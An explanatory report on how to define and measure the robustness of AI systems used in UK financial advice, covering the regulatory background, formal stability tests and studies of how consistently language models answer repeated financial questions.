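# Measuring the robustness of AI models used in financial advice

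## Financial advice and the AI systems used in it

For regulators, financial advice is a recommendation to a particular person about a particular financial product. In the United Kingdom, a firm needs permission to give it from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, and the firm is responsible for what it recommends. Advisers, banks and pension providers now use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from drafting letters to answering customers directly. A system that did well in the firm's tests may do worse when a client words a question oddly, a tax rule changes or a supplier replaces the underlying software. Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps giving acceptable results when its inputs or surroundings change. It is hard to measure in financial advice, partly because what counts as acceptable depends on the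 law as well as on technical performance.

### Information, targeted support and advice

A woman of 50 with £40,000 in a savings account might wonder whether to pay it into her pension. On a bank's website, she can read how tax relief on pension contributions works and that she will not normally be able to take the money out before she is 57. This is general information, which the industry also calls guidance, and it lays out the options without telling her which to choose. An adviser would ask about her earnings, debts, retirement plans and ability to absorb a loss, and would then give her regulated advice, which is a personal recommendation on what to do with the £40,000.

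Targeted support falls between the two, and British firms have been able to offer it since 6 April 2026, according to *Targeted support and the advice gap*, a briefing by the law firm Freeths. A firm defines a group of customers by shared characteristics, prepares a suggestion for that group, and offers it to each member. The UK government's *Targeted Support* (2025) gives the example of people who save too little for retirement. Firms could already warn these customers and can now also suggest an alternative. The woman with £40,000 might be told that people with large cash balances and no expensive debts should consider investing part of the money.

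The government and the FCA introduced targeted support because of growing concern that most consumers do not get the financial help they need, according to the FCA's *Advice Guidance Boundary Review*. Price is one reason. Full advice costs money, while guidance and most targeted support are free, according to Unbiased, a commercial site that matches clients with advisers. An opinion piece in City AM, *The FCA's new targeted support regime risks further confusion for consumers*, argued that the reform deliberately blurs the old line between guidance and advice, which firms, at least, had understood.

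Financial advice, unlike a mere opinion about money, must meet the legal test of suitability, which requires a recommendation to fit the client's aims, finances, knowledge and capacity for loss. The adviser must find these things out before recommending anything. Suitability depends on the match between the recommendation and the client at the time, so a later gain or loss does not settle whether the advice was suitable. For example, if a client wants to help her daughter buy a house in two years but could not withdraw money from her pension by then, the pension is the wrong place for that money, however good the fund.

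The suitability test for targeted support applies to a group of consumers. CMS's *"Targeted support" consultation heralds new era for advice options*, a law firm's account of the proposals before they took effect, said the support had to be suitable for all consumers in the segment, judged on the characteristics that define it. An individual detail such as the daughter's house might therefore never be considered.

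The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, is broader than suitability. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which covers the design and value of products, the clarity of communications and the support customers get afterwards. It applies even to a firm's chatbot that never recommends anything. An accurate answer can still let customers down if most of them misread it. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the FCA criticised firms in October 2026 for assuming their AI outputs were clear without checking.

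### Who answers for wrong advice

A client who believes advice was unsuitable complains first to the firm. If the firm refuses to resolve the complaint, the client can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to use and can order the firm to pay compensation. If the firm has failed, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme may pay instead. The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals at the firm accountable for the areas they manage.

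All of this still applies when a computer wrote the advice. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review that the FCA's board commissioned, concluded that firms remain responsible even when they rely on another company's model. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), four British regulators, including the FCA, said in October 2026 that an AI agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

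Someone who puts the same question to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT has no such route. A company needs the FCA's permission only if it carries on an activity listed in law. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that tools giving general information rather than individualised recommendations are currently outside regulation altogether. He thought the boundary might eventually have to move, but called this a question for society and Parliament.

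If a user types in her salary, her debts and the £40,000, a chatbot may well go beyond general information and give her something that looks exactly like a personal recommendation. Mills warns that such output can resemble a regulated activity but fall outside the rules. Ordinary consumer law may sometimes help her, though how well depends on the circumstances. Debt advisers told the review that they had to guide some clients towards safer options after those clients got wrong information from a general AI service.

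Whether a service legally counts as information or advice depends on what the customer receives, whatever the firm intended. A chatbot that an authorised firm such as a bank set up to give information can therefore end up giving advice partway through a conversation.

### What firms use AI for

Online portfolio services, or robo-advisers, are the oldest kind of automated advice. The customer fills in a questionnaire, fixed rules turn the answers into a risk score, and the score determines which of a few ready-made portfolios the customer gets. Many of these services use no machine learning to pick the portfolio. The same answers always lead to the same result, and the firm can check every possible set of answers. Ten questions with five possible answers each make 9,765,625 combinations, which a computer can easily check.

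That kind of exhaustive check is impossible for a large language model, because nobody can list everything a client might type. Most of the newer uses rely on these models, which are programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to write replies to whatever someone types.

The most limited AI systems used in financial advice assist the adviser. Mills mentions tools that summarise a fact-find (the adviser's record of a client's circumstances) or draft a suitability letter, which tells the client why a recommendation fits. The adviser still decides, but may do so on incomplete facts if the summary leaves out something relevant, such as a daughter's house.

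Chatbots answer customers' questions directly or take them through building a savings plan step by step. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes one firm, which the FCA cited as an example of good practice, that keeps a live list of signs of vulnerability. The firm's chatbot uses the list to flag customers who may need a human adviser.

AI can also sort customers for targeted support by estimating from each customer's data which group they belong to. The suggestion for each group already exists, so the main danger is that the AI puts a customer in the wrong group and they receive a suggestion that suits other people.

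Agents are systems that take actions as well as produce text. Mills gives the example of an agent that moves savings to a better account and asks the customer to authorise each step, and a more autonomous one that manages balances and bills within limits the customer has set while she monitors it. The American investment platforms Robinhood and Public already let customers connect their own agents to trade for them. Mistakes by agents can do more harm because a completed trade cannot be corrected the way a bad sentence in a letter can be before anyone acts on it.

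### One question through the system

Suppose the woman's pension provider gives its advisers an AI system to prepare replies. She writes: "I've got 40k in savings, should I put it in my pension? Might help my daughter with a house in a couple of years."

Software first confirms that she is a customer, removes details the model doesn't need, such as account numbers, and diverts messages that a person should handle, such as those that suggest distress. A search program then looks through the firm's library and her client record for relevant passages, such as this year's pension tax rules, the terms of her plan, and the notes of her last meeting. This step, called retrieval, is meant to base the answer on documents the firm has approved rather than on what the model learned in training.

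The model receives the firm's standing instructions, the retrieved passages and her message, and produces a draft. Other software then checks the draft. Some checks follow simple rules, such as requiring a risk warning. Others may use a second model to compare the figures in the draft with the retrieved documents. Finally, an adviser approves, edits or discards the draft, and the firm keeps a record.

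A later step may not catch an error made in an earlier one. If the search returns last year's tax limit, the model may repeat it accurately, and a check that compares the draft with the same out-of-date document will find nothing wrong. If the draft omits the daughter's house, the recommendation can be unsuitable even though every figure is right. The adviser is the last person who can catch that omission, and can do so only if the screen shows the original message beside the draft. Mills makes the general point that human oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model's output.

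The FCA distinguishes between an AI model and an AI system because the risks and benefits can only be understood in the specific use. The model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. The FCA's *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026) broadly defines the system as including the model, the context and main risks of its use, the firm's governance, the part that humans play, the controls on inputs and outputs, and the techniques for evaluating it. Two firms can license the same model and end up with very different systems, one with a well-kept library and attentive advisers and the other with neither. A model's high score on a public test is therefore weak evidence about either firm's system.

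The distinction also matters in practice because firms often know little about the models they buy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of respondents said they relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had built themselves, compared with 24% for systems from outside suppliers. A firm that knows little about a supplier's model cannot examine how the model works inside, but it can test the system around it. However, testing one firm's system at a time misses the risk that a fault in a model used by many firms will affect all of them at once.

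### How many people and firms

About 9% of British adults receive traditional regulated advice in a year, according to the FCA's Financial Lives survey of May 2024, which Mills cites. The review also commissioned an online survey about attitudes to AI, of 5,026 people with bank accounts, in April 2026. Of these, 26% agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice and 36% disagreed. Among people who already used AI for their finances, 57% agreed. Only 40% of all respondents knew that they would have no formal recourse if something went wrong.

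Estimates of how many people use AI in this way vary considerably with the question asked. In the same survey, 16% of people who did any personal finance task had used AI to help. The share was 34% among people who had shopped for investments in the past year and 45% among those seeking debt advice, although the latter made up only 2% of the sample, or roughly 100 people. The FCA estimates that four in five investors between 18 and 40 with little experience have turned to AI for help. TechRadar's *Younger adults will consult AI before a financial advisor on money problems* reports the lowest figure, from a consumer survey of 2,000 adults in which 11% of under-45s sought financial advice from chatbots and 9% went to human advisers. Most of the spread probably comes from the difference between looking something up before investing and asking a chatbot for advice.

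The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which reports a survey carried out with the FCA, is the main source on firms' use of AI. The survey found that 86% of respondents used AI, up from 75% in 2024, and that generative AI made up 56% of the systems they reported. About 80% had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than one in ten used or planned to use agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

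The survey had only 196 respondents, and most of the detailed findings come from the 105 that completed it in full, so the 2% amounts to about two firms. Participation was voluntary, as Whittaker (2026) pointed out in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, and firms with something to report were probably more likely to respond. The ten largest users accounted for 43% of all the systems. The mix of respondents and the scope of the questions also changed after 2024, which makes the rise from 75% hard to interpret. The survey covers banks, insurers and other financial firms together, so it gives no figure for advice alone.

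The number of AI systems in use does not measure how robust they are. In April 2025, the FCA asked how to tell whether an AI model in financial services is "sufficiently robust".

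## What "robust" means for a system that gives advice

The FCA's *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) does not define "robust". Its worked example, about a lender with a predictive model, applies the word to the model's credit decisions, to the outside data the model uses, and to the model itself, which should keep the lender financially viable. A model can be robust in one of these senses but not another. If it rejects every doubtful applicant, it may protect the lender through a recession, but an applicant would hardly call its decisions robust if one late phone bill could change them. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports that respondents saw a lack of guidance on how to measure robustness.

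### Definitions in use

Most formal definitions of robustness go back to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish joint technical standards. In a draft standard on testing neural networks, the family of models that includes large language models, ISO (2025) defines robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the phrase "under a variety of circumstances", taken from another ISO/IEC document. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires robustness in high-risk systems but does not define it. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach "an appropriate level" of robustness and be "as resilient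 as possible" to errors and faults.

| Source | What must hold | Against what | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | Level of performance | Any circumstances, inside or outside a domain that the developer defines | Within a threshold that the developer normally sets before testing |
| NIST | Level of performance, with little harm to people in unexpected settings | A variety of circumstances, including unforeseen uses | Human judgement sets the threshold |
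| European Commission | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Errors, faults and inconsistencies, with attacks in a separate paragraph | "As resilient as possible" |
| FCA | Credit decisions, outside data or the model | No list of changes | "Sufficiently" |

The phrase "any circumstances" can't be taken literally, because every model performs worse under some conditions, as Freiesleben and Grote (2023) point out in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of robustness. The ISO draft avoids this problem by having the developer define a domain, the range of inputs the system should handle. Its example is a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany, where background noise tests robustness inside the domain and Austrian German tests it outside. For a British pension chatbot, bad spelling would fall inside the domain, and a client who has just moved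 to Spain would probably fall outside it. The firm still has to decide how the chatbot should respond to that client. NIST's wording helps because it covers limiting harm in unexpected settings as well as maintaining performance, so passing her to an adviser could satisfy it.

The requirement that a system "maintain its level" is relative to its usual performance. A system that gives suitable advice half the time meets this requirement if it still does so when clients misspell words.

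The sources also disagree about whether robustness includes resistance to attacks. ISO's definition includes resistance to inputs designed to cause errors. The EU puts such inputs in its paragraph on cybersecurity, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) reads the robustness paragraph as covering unintentional causes. On that reading, a firm that had never tried to trick its chatbot could meet the EU robustness requirement but not the ISO definition. Nolte and colleagues also find a tension in the Act between "appropriate", which suggests a level that is good enough for the purpose, and "as resilient as possible", which suggests that the developer should keep improving the system. The Act sets no numerical threshold for either. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (November 2026) still presented Article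 15 as a checklist of open questions, such as whether the developer had looked for EU-approved benchmarks.

More precise general wording might not help much. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, compared two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One research group attacked its kidney-cancer classifier with six kinds of deliberately altered image. The other trained a tuberculosis classifier on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both groups measured the change in performance with the same metric, but a good result on one test would be almost no evidence of a good result on the other. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that "robust" means little until someone specifies what should stay stable and against which changes.

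### An example client

Suppose a 52-year-old client has £40,000 in cash and £6,000 of credit-card debt at 24% a year, and she needs the cash for a house in three years. The debt costs her £1,440 a year while the balance stays the same, whereas £6,000 in a savings account paying 4% would earn £240. A suitable plan is to repay the card now and keep the other £34,000 in savings accounts she can empty within three years.

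Advice to put all £40,000 into shares is unsuitable because a 30% fall in the market just before her purchase would leave her with £28,000, the card debt still unpaid, and no time to wait for a recovery. The advice would be unsuitable even if the market rose 30%.

### A formal version

Write *x* for the client's case, meaning everything the system receives about her, and *f(x)* for the recommendation it gives. Let *N(x)* be the set of permitted changes, which are altered versions *x′* of her case that should leave the advice as it was. Let *d* measure the distance between two recommendations, and let *ε* be the largest distance that the firm will accept. The system is robust for this client if

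*d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ ε* for every *x′* in *N(x)*.

Freiesleben and Grote state the idea more generally, calling the thing that should hold steady the target. The target need not be the recommendation. It could be the share of clients who get suitable advice, or the reasons in a suitability letter, which may vary even when the recommendation does not. They also treat robustness as causal, so the tester has to change something and observe the effect. For example, a tester can isolate the effect of broken English by rewriting one client's message and comparing the advice given for each version. Comparing different clients would not isolate it, because those who write in broken English may also have less money.

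Nobody can compute anything from the formula until someone has chosen *N*, *d* and *ε*.

Typing errors and a different order of facts are easy to include in a robustness test. Replacing "in three years" with "in about three years" is harder, because an adviser might take "about" to mean that the date can slip. ISO also recommends that firms test meaningful combinations of changes, since a system may handle a typing error or an unusual order alone but fail when both occur together.

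A useful measure of the distance between two pieces of advice has to weigh differences by what they do to the client, so someone has to hold a view about good advice. Counting the pounds that would go somewhere else is not enough. The suitable plan repays the £6,000 card debt and puts the other £34,000 into savings. A plan that leaves the card unpaid and saves all £40,000 differs from it by £6,000, and so does one that repays the card, saves £28,000 and puts £6,000 into shares. Leaving the card unpaid costs the client about £1,200 a year for certain, after the extra savings interest, whereas the shares might make money or might lose £1,800 in a 30% fall. Moving the whole £34,000 to an equivalent savings account at another bank counts as a distance of £34,000 but hardly matters. Comparing the wording of the replies is worse still, since "you should buy shares" and "you should not buy shares"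 differ by one word.

Robustness depends on how much change in the output is tolerated. ISO uses "stability" when the output must not change and "sensitivity" when it may change within a limit. Freiesleben and Grote would allow a tool that supports medical decisions much less change than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Advice is presumably closer to medicine, but that comparison doesn't set a numerical limit. Respondents to the FCA asked whether a system needed 90% or 95% accuracy, and how the answer should vary with the use. Different mistakes may also need different tolerances. A firm could accept many unnecessary referrals to an adviser but almost no unsuitable recommendations.

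The word "every" in the formula is also a choice. For Freiesleben and Grote, a single bad case within the permitted changes makes the system not robust, however unlikely that case is. One method in the ISO draft instead compares the percentage of failed tests with a threshold. If the firm rewords the client's message 1,000 times and the system recommends shares three times, it fails on the strict reading but passes at a threshold of 1%. The strict reading suits a regulator who cares about clients in those three cases, but no tester can try every possible message, so firms will report percentages.

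Agents add another difficulty because their steps build on each other. A sequence of transfers could leave the client unable to pay for the house even if each transfer looked reasonable. ISO calls the relevant property reachability, meaning whether a system can ever enter any state the tester has listed. According to the draft, sampling can miss some of the sequences that lead to those states.

#### Stable advice can be bad advice

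A system that tells every client to put everything into shares passes the formal test perfectly, because no rewording changes its answer and the distance is always zero. Freiesleben and Grote accept that robustness is relative to a starting point, and say that testing for it only makes sense once a model performs well enough in ordinary conditions.

For advice, one can add that condition explicitly. Let *S(x)* be the set of suitable recommendations for case *x*. The set usually contains more than one. For example, a one-year fixed account and an instant-access account might both suit the client. An irrelevant change is one that does not change this set, so *S(x′) = S(x)*. If the original recommendation and everything within *ε* of it are in the set, a system that passes the stability test must also give suitable advice after the change.

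The tolerance should depend on how much room a client's plan leaves under the firm's policy. Suppose the policy allows the client at most £2,000 in shares. A plan with no shares leaves £2,000 of room, so a tolerance of £1,500 is safe. A plan with £1,800 in shares leaves only £200, and the same tolerance would let a reworded message produce a plan with £3,300 in shares, which breaks the policy. A single tolerance for all clients is therefore hard to defend, although it is much easier to administer.

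The formula is also practical because an adviser has to judge only the original case, and software can then compare thousands of rewordings with it. Testing suitability directly would need a judgement on each rewording.

### Changes that should and should not alter the advice

The stability test covers only irrelevant changes. A relevant change alters which recommendations are suitable, so a system that gives the same advice afterwards may be wrong. Even a small relevant change can justify a large change in advice. If a firm allows no shares for money that a client needs within five years, moving the date from four years and eleven months to five years and one month may rightly shift thousands of pounds into shares. The common intuition that a robust model responds to small changes in input with small changes in output can therefore be false for advice. Tamponi and colleagues reject that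 intuition for a different reason, that it is too abstract to use.

| Change to the example client's case | Effect on suitable advice |
|---|---|
| She writes "40k" instead of "£40,000" | None |
| She mentions the card debt last instead of first | None |
| She adds that a colleague doubled his money in shares | None |
| The card charges no interest until after she buys the house | Repaying at once matters much less |
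| She has no card debt | The £6,000 can go into savings as well |
| She needs the money in 15 years | Shares become possible for part of it, after she repays the card |

Changing her age from 52 to 32 can change the right advice, even though she will still spend the money in three years and the risk of holding shares is the same. A 32-year-old who has never owned a home can open a Lifetime ISA, a savings account that closes to new savers at 40 and adds a government bonus towards a first home. Whether a change is relevant therefore depends on current products and rules, and a software tester who doesn't know them could easily mislabel it.

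Descriptions of feeling are harder still. Suppose the firm asks the client how she would feel about losing £4,000 of the £40,000, and she replies "a setback" in one version and "a disaster" in another. If she needs the full amount for the house, the system should recommend savings accounts in both versions, and it fails if it moves money into shares because she wrote "setback".

Now suppose she has another £150,000 that she doesn't need. She could afford the loss, so her attitude to it counts for more, and "disaster" may be a good reason to keep her out of shares. She may also use the word for minor setbacks. If experienced advisers disagree about what she means, a tester has no agreed label to check the system against. The tester could keep only the changes that a panel of advisers agree on, but the test would then leave out the ambiguous messages that real clients send, and the score would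 probably overstate the system's robustness. Alternatively, the right response to both words might be a question, such as how much she could lose and still buy the house. That seems closer to what a good adviser does, but it means that the distance *d* has to cover questions as well as recommendations, so it can't be measured only in pounds.

Some changes are relevant to only one part of the response. If the client adds that she can't sleep because of the card, the suitable plan for the £40,000 stays the same, but the firm may need to write to her differently or have a person call. A test that required identical output would penalise a system for adjusting its response to her distress.

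### Qualities that are easy to confuse with robustness

NIST uses the ISO definition of accuracy, which is closeness to the true value or to a value accepted as true. For advice, that means agreement with what competent advisers would recommend. A system could agree with them on 96% of cases that the firm's staff wrote in full sentences but only 70% of messages from actual clients. It would be accurate on the staff's cases but not robust to the way clients write. NIST warns that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Accuracy also has a looser meaning for AI than for other software. *ISO/IEC 25059*, arc42's summary of the quality standard for AI systems, explains that the standard changed its definition of correctness because these systems are usually not correct in all observed circumstances.

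Consistency is how often a system gives the same recommendation for the same case. The system that puts everyone into shares is perfectly consistent, but its advice is always unsuitable for the example client. A less extreme system might give her the right plan 100 times out of 100, then recommend shares when she writes "40k". It would still count as consistent, because consistency only compares answers to an identical case.

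Reliability has at least two official meanings. NIST uses an ISO definition in which an item performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A document from the Bureau of Indian Standards quotes another, "consistent intended behaviour and results", which doesn't specify whose intentions count. An advice system that ran for eleven months without a mistake would be reliable under the conditions of that tax year. If it then made mistakes in April, when the tax rules changed, it would not have been robust to the change. ISO's quality model for AI makes this distinction less clear by treating robustness as a component of reliability.

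Resilience concerns adversity and recovery. A draft from ISO (2024) defines it as the ability to provide the required capability under adversity, and notes that this capability can differ from the one required in normal operation. A chatbot is resilient if, when it loses its connection to the firm's documents, it sends clients to a telephone line and is back in ten minutes. The same chatbot may not be robust, because it may recommend shares when a client misspells "mortgage". Article 15 explains robustness in terms of resilience, which makes the two easy to confuse.

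Fairness and robustness partly overlap. If changing a client's name from a man's to a woman's alters the recommendation, the system is treating an irrelevant change as relevant, and the formal test above would catch it. Freiesleben and Grote cite this kind of check as an example of robustness in a model's predictions. But the test compares versions of one client, so it can't detect unfairness to people the system never serves. NIST points out that a system can produce balanced results across groups and still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. For example, a chatbot that gives identical advice under every name is robust to name changes, but it is still unfair to blind clients if screen-reading software can't read its web page.

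A system is explainable if people can find out how it reached its result. Everyone can understand a one-line program that recommends savings accounts for money needed in less than 36 months and shares for anything else, but the program isn't robust. It recommends shares to the example client, who said three years, and would have recommended savings accounts if she had said 35 months. Some respondents to the FCA suggested that consistently good, robust outcomes might give enough assurance even when nobody can explain the model's workings in detail. That may be reasonable for some uses, but the argument is weaker for regulated advice, because the client should also learn why the recommendation suits her, and a system can give the same recommendation each time for a different reason.

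### A robust system with a fragile model inside

The FCA asked about a robust "model", but clients interact only with the whole system, which can be more robust than the model it contains.

Suppose a model reads 10,000 messages from clients who, like the example client, need their money soon, and wrongly recommends shares in 400 of them (4%), depending on how the client words the message. The firm adds a rule that blocks any recommendation of shares for money needed within five years and sends the case to an adviser. If the rule catches 95% of the bad drafts, only 20 clients (0.2%) receive unsuitable advice, though the model is as fragile as before. ISO's draft accepts organisational measures such as handing control to an operator, and Article 15 accepts backup and fail-safe plans. The ISO draft adds that the assessment can then focus on whether the system detects the cases it should hand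 over.

The 95% is the weak point of this calculation. The rule depends on when the client wants her money. If the same model extracts that date from her message, it may misread "three years" as "thirty", recommend shares, and pass the wrong date to the rule, which would then allow the recommendation. Because the model and the rule would fail together, the rule would catch far fewer than 95% of mistakes. Having the client pick the date from a menu removes that particular source of shared error.

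A system can also achieve a perfect score by referring every client to a human adviser, which defeats the purpose of having it. An evaluation therefore has to report the share of cases the system refers alongside its failure rate. It also has to check that advisers read the drafts they approve, since they may stop doing so if nearly all the referrals turn out to be harmless.

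## Whether the same question gets the same answer

The mildest test of robustness is to give the system the same client's case twice and compare the two recommendations. Older robo-advisers pass automatically because they follow fixed rules, but a system built on a large language model may recommend repaying a debt in one run and buying shares in the next. The client and the adviser would probably not notice, since they see only one answer.

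### Why answers vary

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token it could write next, and software normally picks one at random in line with those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called the temperature controls how random the pick is. Lowering it from 1 to *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If "repay" has a 60% chance and "invest" 40% at a temperature of 1, "repay" has about 88% at 0.2, and at 0 the software always picks it. One early word can determine the advice, because the model continues from what it has already written. After "You should invest", it will probably go on to give reasons for buying shares.

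Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model always choose the most probable token, but answers can still differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traced the remaining variation mainly to changes in how many requests a server processes together. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. On a machine that kept three digits, (1,230 + 4) + 4 would come to 1,230, because each 4 disappears in rounding, but 1,230 + (4 + 4) would come to 1,240. The number of requests in a batch affects how the chips split up long sums, so the number of other people using the service can slightly change a token's probability, and sometimes which token is most probable.

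The company gave a model with 235 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 replies. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers made the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. With this change, a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 replies. The same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described a version of this fix for SGLang, a program that runs models on servers.

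A firm that runs its own model can install such software, but one that rents a model over the internet usually can't, and it may not be able to control the temperature either. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 does not let users set the temperature to zero (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, *AI Financial Advice*, 2026).

Other parts of an advice system can also make answers vary. If the search program returns the same passages in a different order, the model receives a different input. In *LLM Output Drift*, a study of repeated runs on financial tasks, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) attributed some of the variation at temperature 0 to search order, and wrote a rule that keeps that order constant. They use "output drift" to mean differences between runs, which can occur even when nothing has changed since launch.

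### Running the test

The tester first holds constant everything that could affect the advice, including the client's message and record, the firm's instructions, the document library and the model version. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, distinguishes a live rerun, where the system looks up its data again, from a controlled replay, where the tester supplies frozen data. If a tax limit changes between two live runs, the advice may rightly change too, and the tester could mistake this for inconsistency. The tester also needs to check which settings the software actually sent. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the logs recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, but the requests had omitted that setting.

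The next step is to run the case many times, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier answers cannot affect later ones. Spreading the runs over busy and quiet hours makes sense because server traffic is one cause of variation. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, ran each of their finance and accounting tasks 50 times over 50 days. A period that long captures more of the ordinary variation, but the supplier might update the model partway through.

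The tester then reduces each reply to its recommendation, since two long replies rarely match word for word. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, had each model return only the percentage of the client's financial assets to hold in shares. Numbers are easy to compare, but most clients receive advice as text. Choukhmane and colleagues let the model write freely and used a second model to convert its reply into dollar amounts under fixed rules.

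The second model's output also varies, so Choukhmane and colleagues measured its contribution separately. They ran the whole process five times for each person, then converted one fixed piece of advice five times. For the median person, the standard deviation of the recommended share of equities was 6.5 percentage points when they repeated the whole process and 1.6 points when they repeated only the conversion. Most of the variation therefore came from the advice.

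Replies that the software cannot read need their own category. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the software filled in the last label on its list whenever it found no valid decision in a reply, and the logs did not mark these cases. Three unreadable replies to the same question would therefore have looked like perfect agreement.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose a tester asks the system 20 times to advise the 52-year-old client with £40,000 in cash and £6,000 of card debt. It tells her to repay the debt first in 17 runs and to invest everything in shares in the other 3.

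The simplest measure is the share of runs that give the most common answer, here 17 of 20, or 85%. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) uses this measure for the decisions of financial agents.

Another measure is how often two runs agree. Twenty runs make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. The 17 matching answers make 136 agreeing pairs and the other 3, which also match each other, make 3 more, so 139 of the 190 pairs agree, or about 73%. If two identical clients each received one of these answers, chosen at random, there would be a 27% chance that they got different advice. The agreement rate is below 85% because a pair disagrees when only one of its runs gives the unusual answer.

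A stricter measure counts a case as consistent only if every run agrees. The example fails this measure, and a system like it would usually fail given enough runs. If each run independently has an 85% chance of recommending repayment, all runs agree about 62% of the time with three runs and about 27% of the time with eight. Khatchadourian's protocol shows the same effect for a system that gives its usual answer 90% of the time, where the rate of full agreement falls from 73% with three runs to 43% with eight. A supplier could therefore make its system look more consistent by running each case fewer times, so a firm comparing two systems should use the same number of runs for both.

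Agreement can also be high because one answer is very common. Suppose 95% of a system's recommendations, across all clients, are for savings accounts and the other 5% are for one other product. Two runs for randomly chosen clients would then match about 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), so a 92% match rate between two runs for the same client is only slightly better than chance. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that Wang and Wang use, corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance agreement by the largest improvement possible. Here it is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

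All these figures would be the same if 17 runs had told the client to invest everything and 3 had told her to repay the card. The share of unsuitable answers matters most to clients. In the example it is 15%, so about 150 of every 1,000 clients in her position would get the harmful advice, compared with about 850 if the results were reversed. A consistency test should therefore report the share of unsuitable answers as well as the agreement.

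### How consistent models are on financial tasks

Choukhmane and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with prompts that 952 American adults wrote about their own finances. Over five runs, the recommended equity share had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, and the median person's recommended spending had a standard deviation of $3,220 a year. If the answers follow a bell curve, two answers to the same prompt would differ by about 7 points of equity share on average, which is nearly £3,000 on savings of £40,000.

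Bakshi and colleagues found much less variation in October 2026. They gave seven models the profiles of 200 real American households twice and compared the share each answer put in stocks. The average gap between the two answers ranged from 0.6 percentage points for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 4.2 for Mistral Large 4, or £240 to £1,680 on £40,000. The average gap was 1 point for both Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

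The models were newer, but the form of the question probably explains part of the difference. Each of the 200 profiles listed the client's age, income, wealth and attitude to risk, and the model had to return one number. Only 34% of the people in the other study mentioned a dollar amount when they described their situation, so GPT-5.2 had to assume more and could answer in more ways. A firm that collects the facts before it asks for a recommendation should therefore see less variation than a general chatbot's users. A small average gap can still include large changes for a few clients. An average of 1 point could mean that every client's advice moved by 1 point, or that it moved by 50 points for one client in 50 and not at all for the rest.

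Tasks that end in a choice between a few options show the same problem. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (November 2026) tested AI agents that analysed simulated market data and judged whether it contained a signal that predicts returns. Each agent ran three times on identical data. For the strongest models, Opus, Sol and Terra, all three conclusions matched in 70% to 85% of cases, and two runs disagreed 12% to 20% of the time. For Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, all three matched in 45% of the data sets that contained no signal and 15% of those that contained a weak one. Each three-run figure is based on only 20 data sets, and each two-run figure on only 40.

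Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* reports higher agreement for GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model handled 100 invented cases three times, 50 of them alerts about suspicious transactions and 50 errors in financial data. On average, 94% to 95% of the runs on a case gave the most common decision for that case. With three runs per case, the decision could have varied in up to about one case in six.

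The steps behind those decisions varied far more. The full sequence of lookups, including what the agent searched for and what it found, matched in only 45% to 52% of runs. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 decided in all three runs to refer a data error to a person, but one run had less evidence because it used a slightly different search phrase and found no relevant history. The other two found a record of 50 earlier cases. An advice system that searches a client's file for "mortgage" and misses a note about "buying a house" could likewise reach the right recommendation by luck.

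Average scores on a set of questions are much steadier than individual answers. *QuantEval* (2026), a benchmark of financial questions, ran three models three times with sampling on, and their scores on knowledge and reasoning varied by less than half a percentage point. Stable benchmark scores are weak evidence of consistent advice, because a system tested on 100 clients could give wrong advice to clients 1 to 20 in one run and clients 21 to 40 in the next, and score 80% both times.

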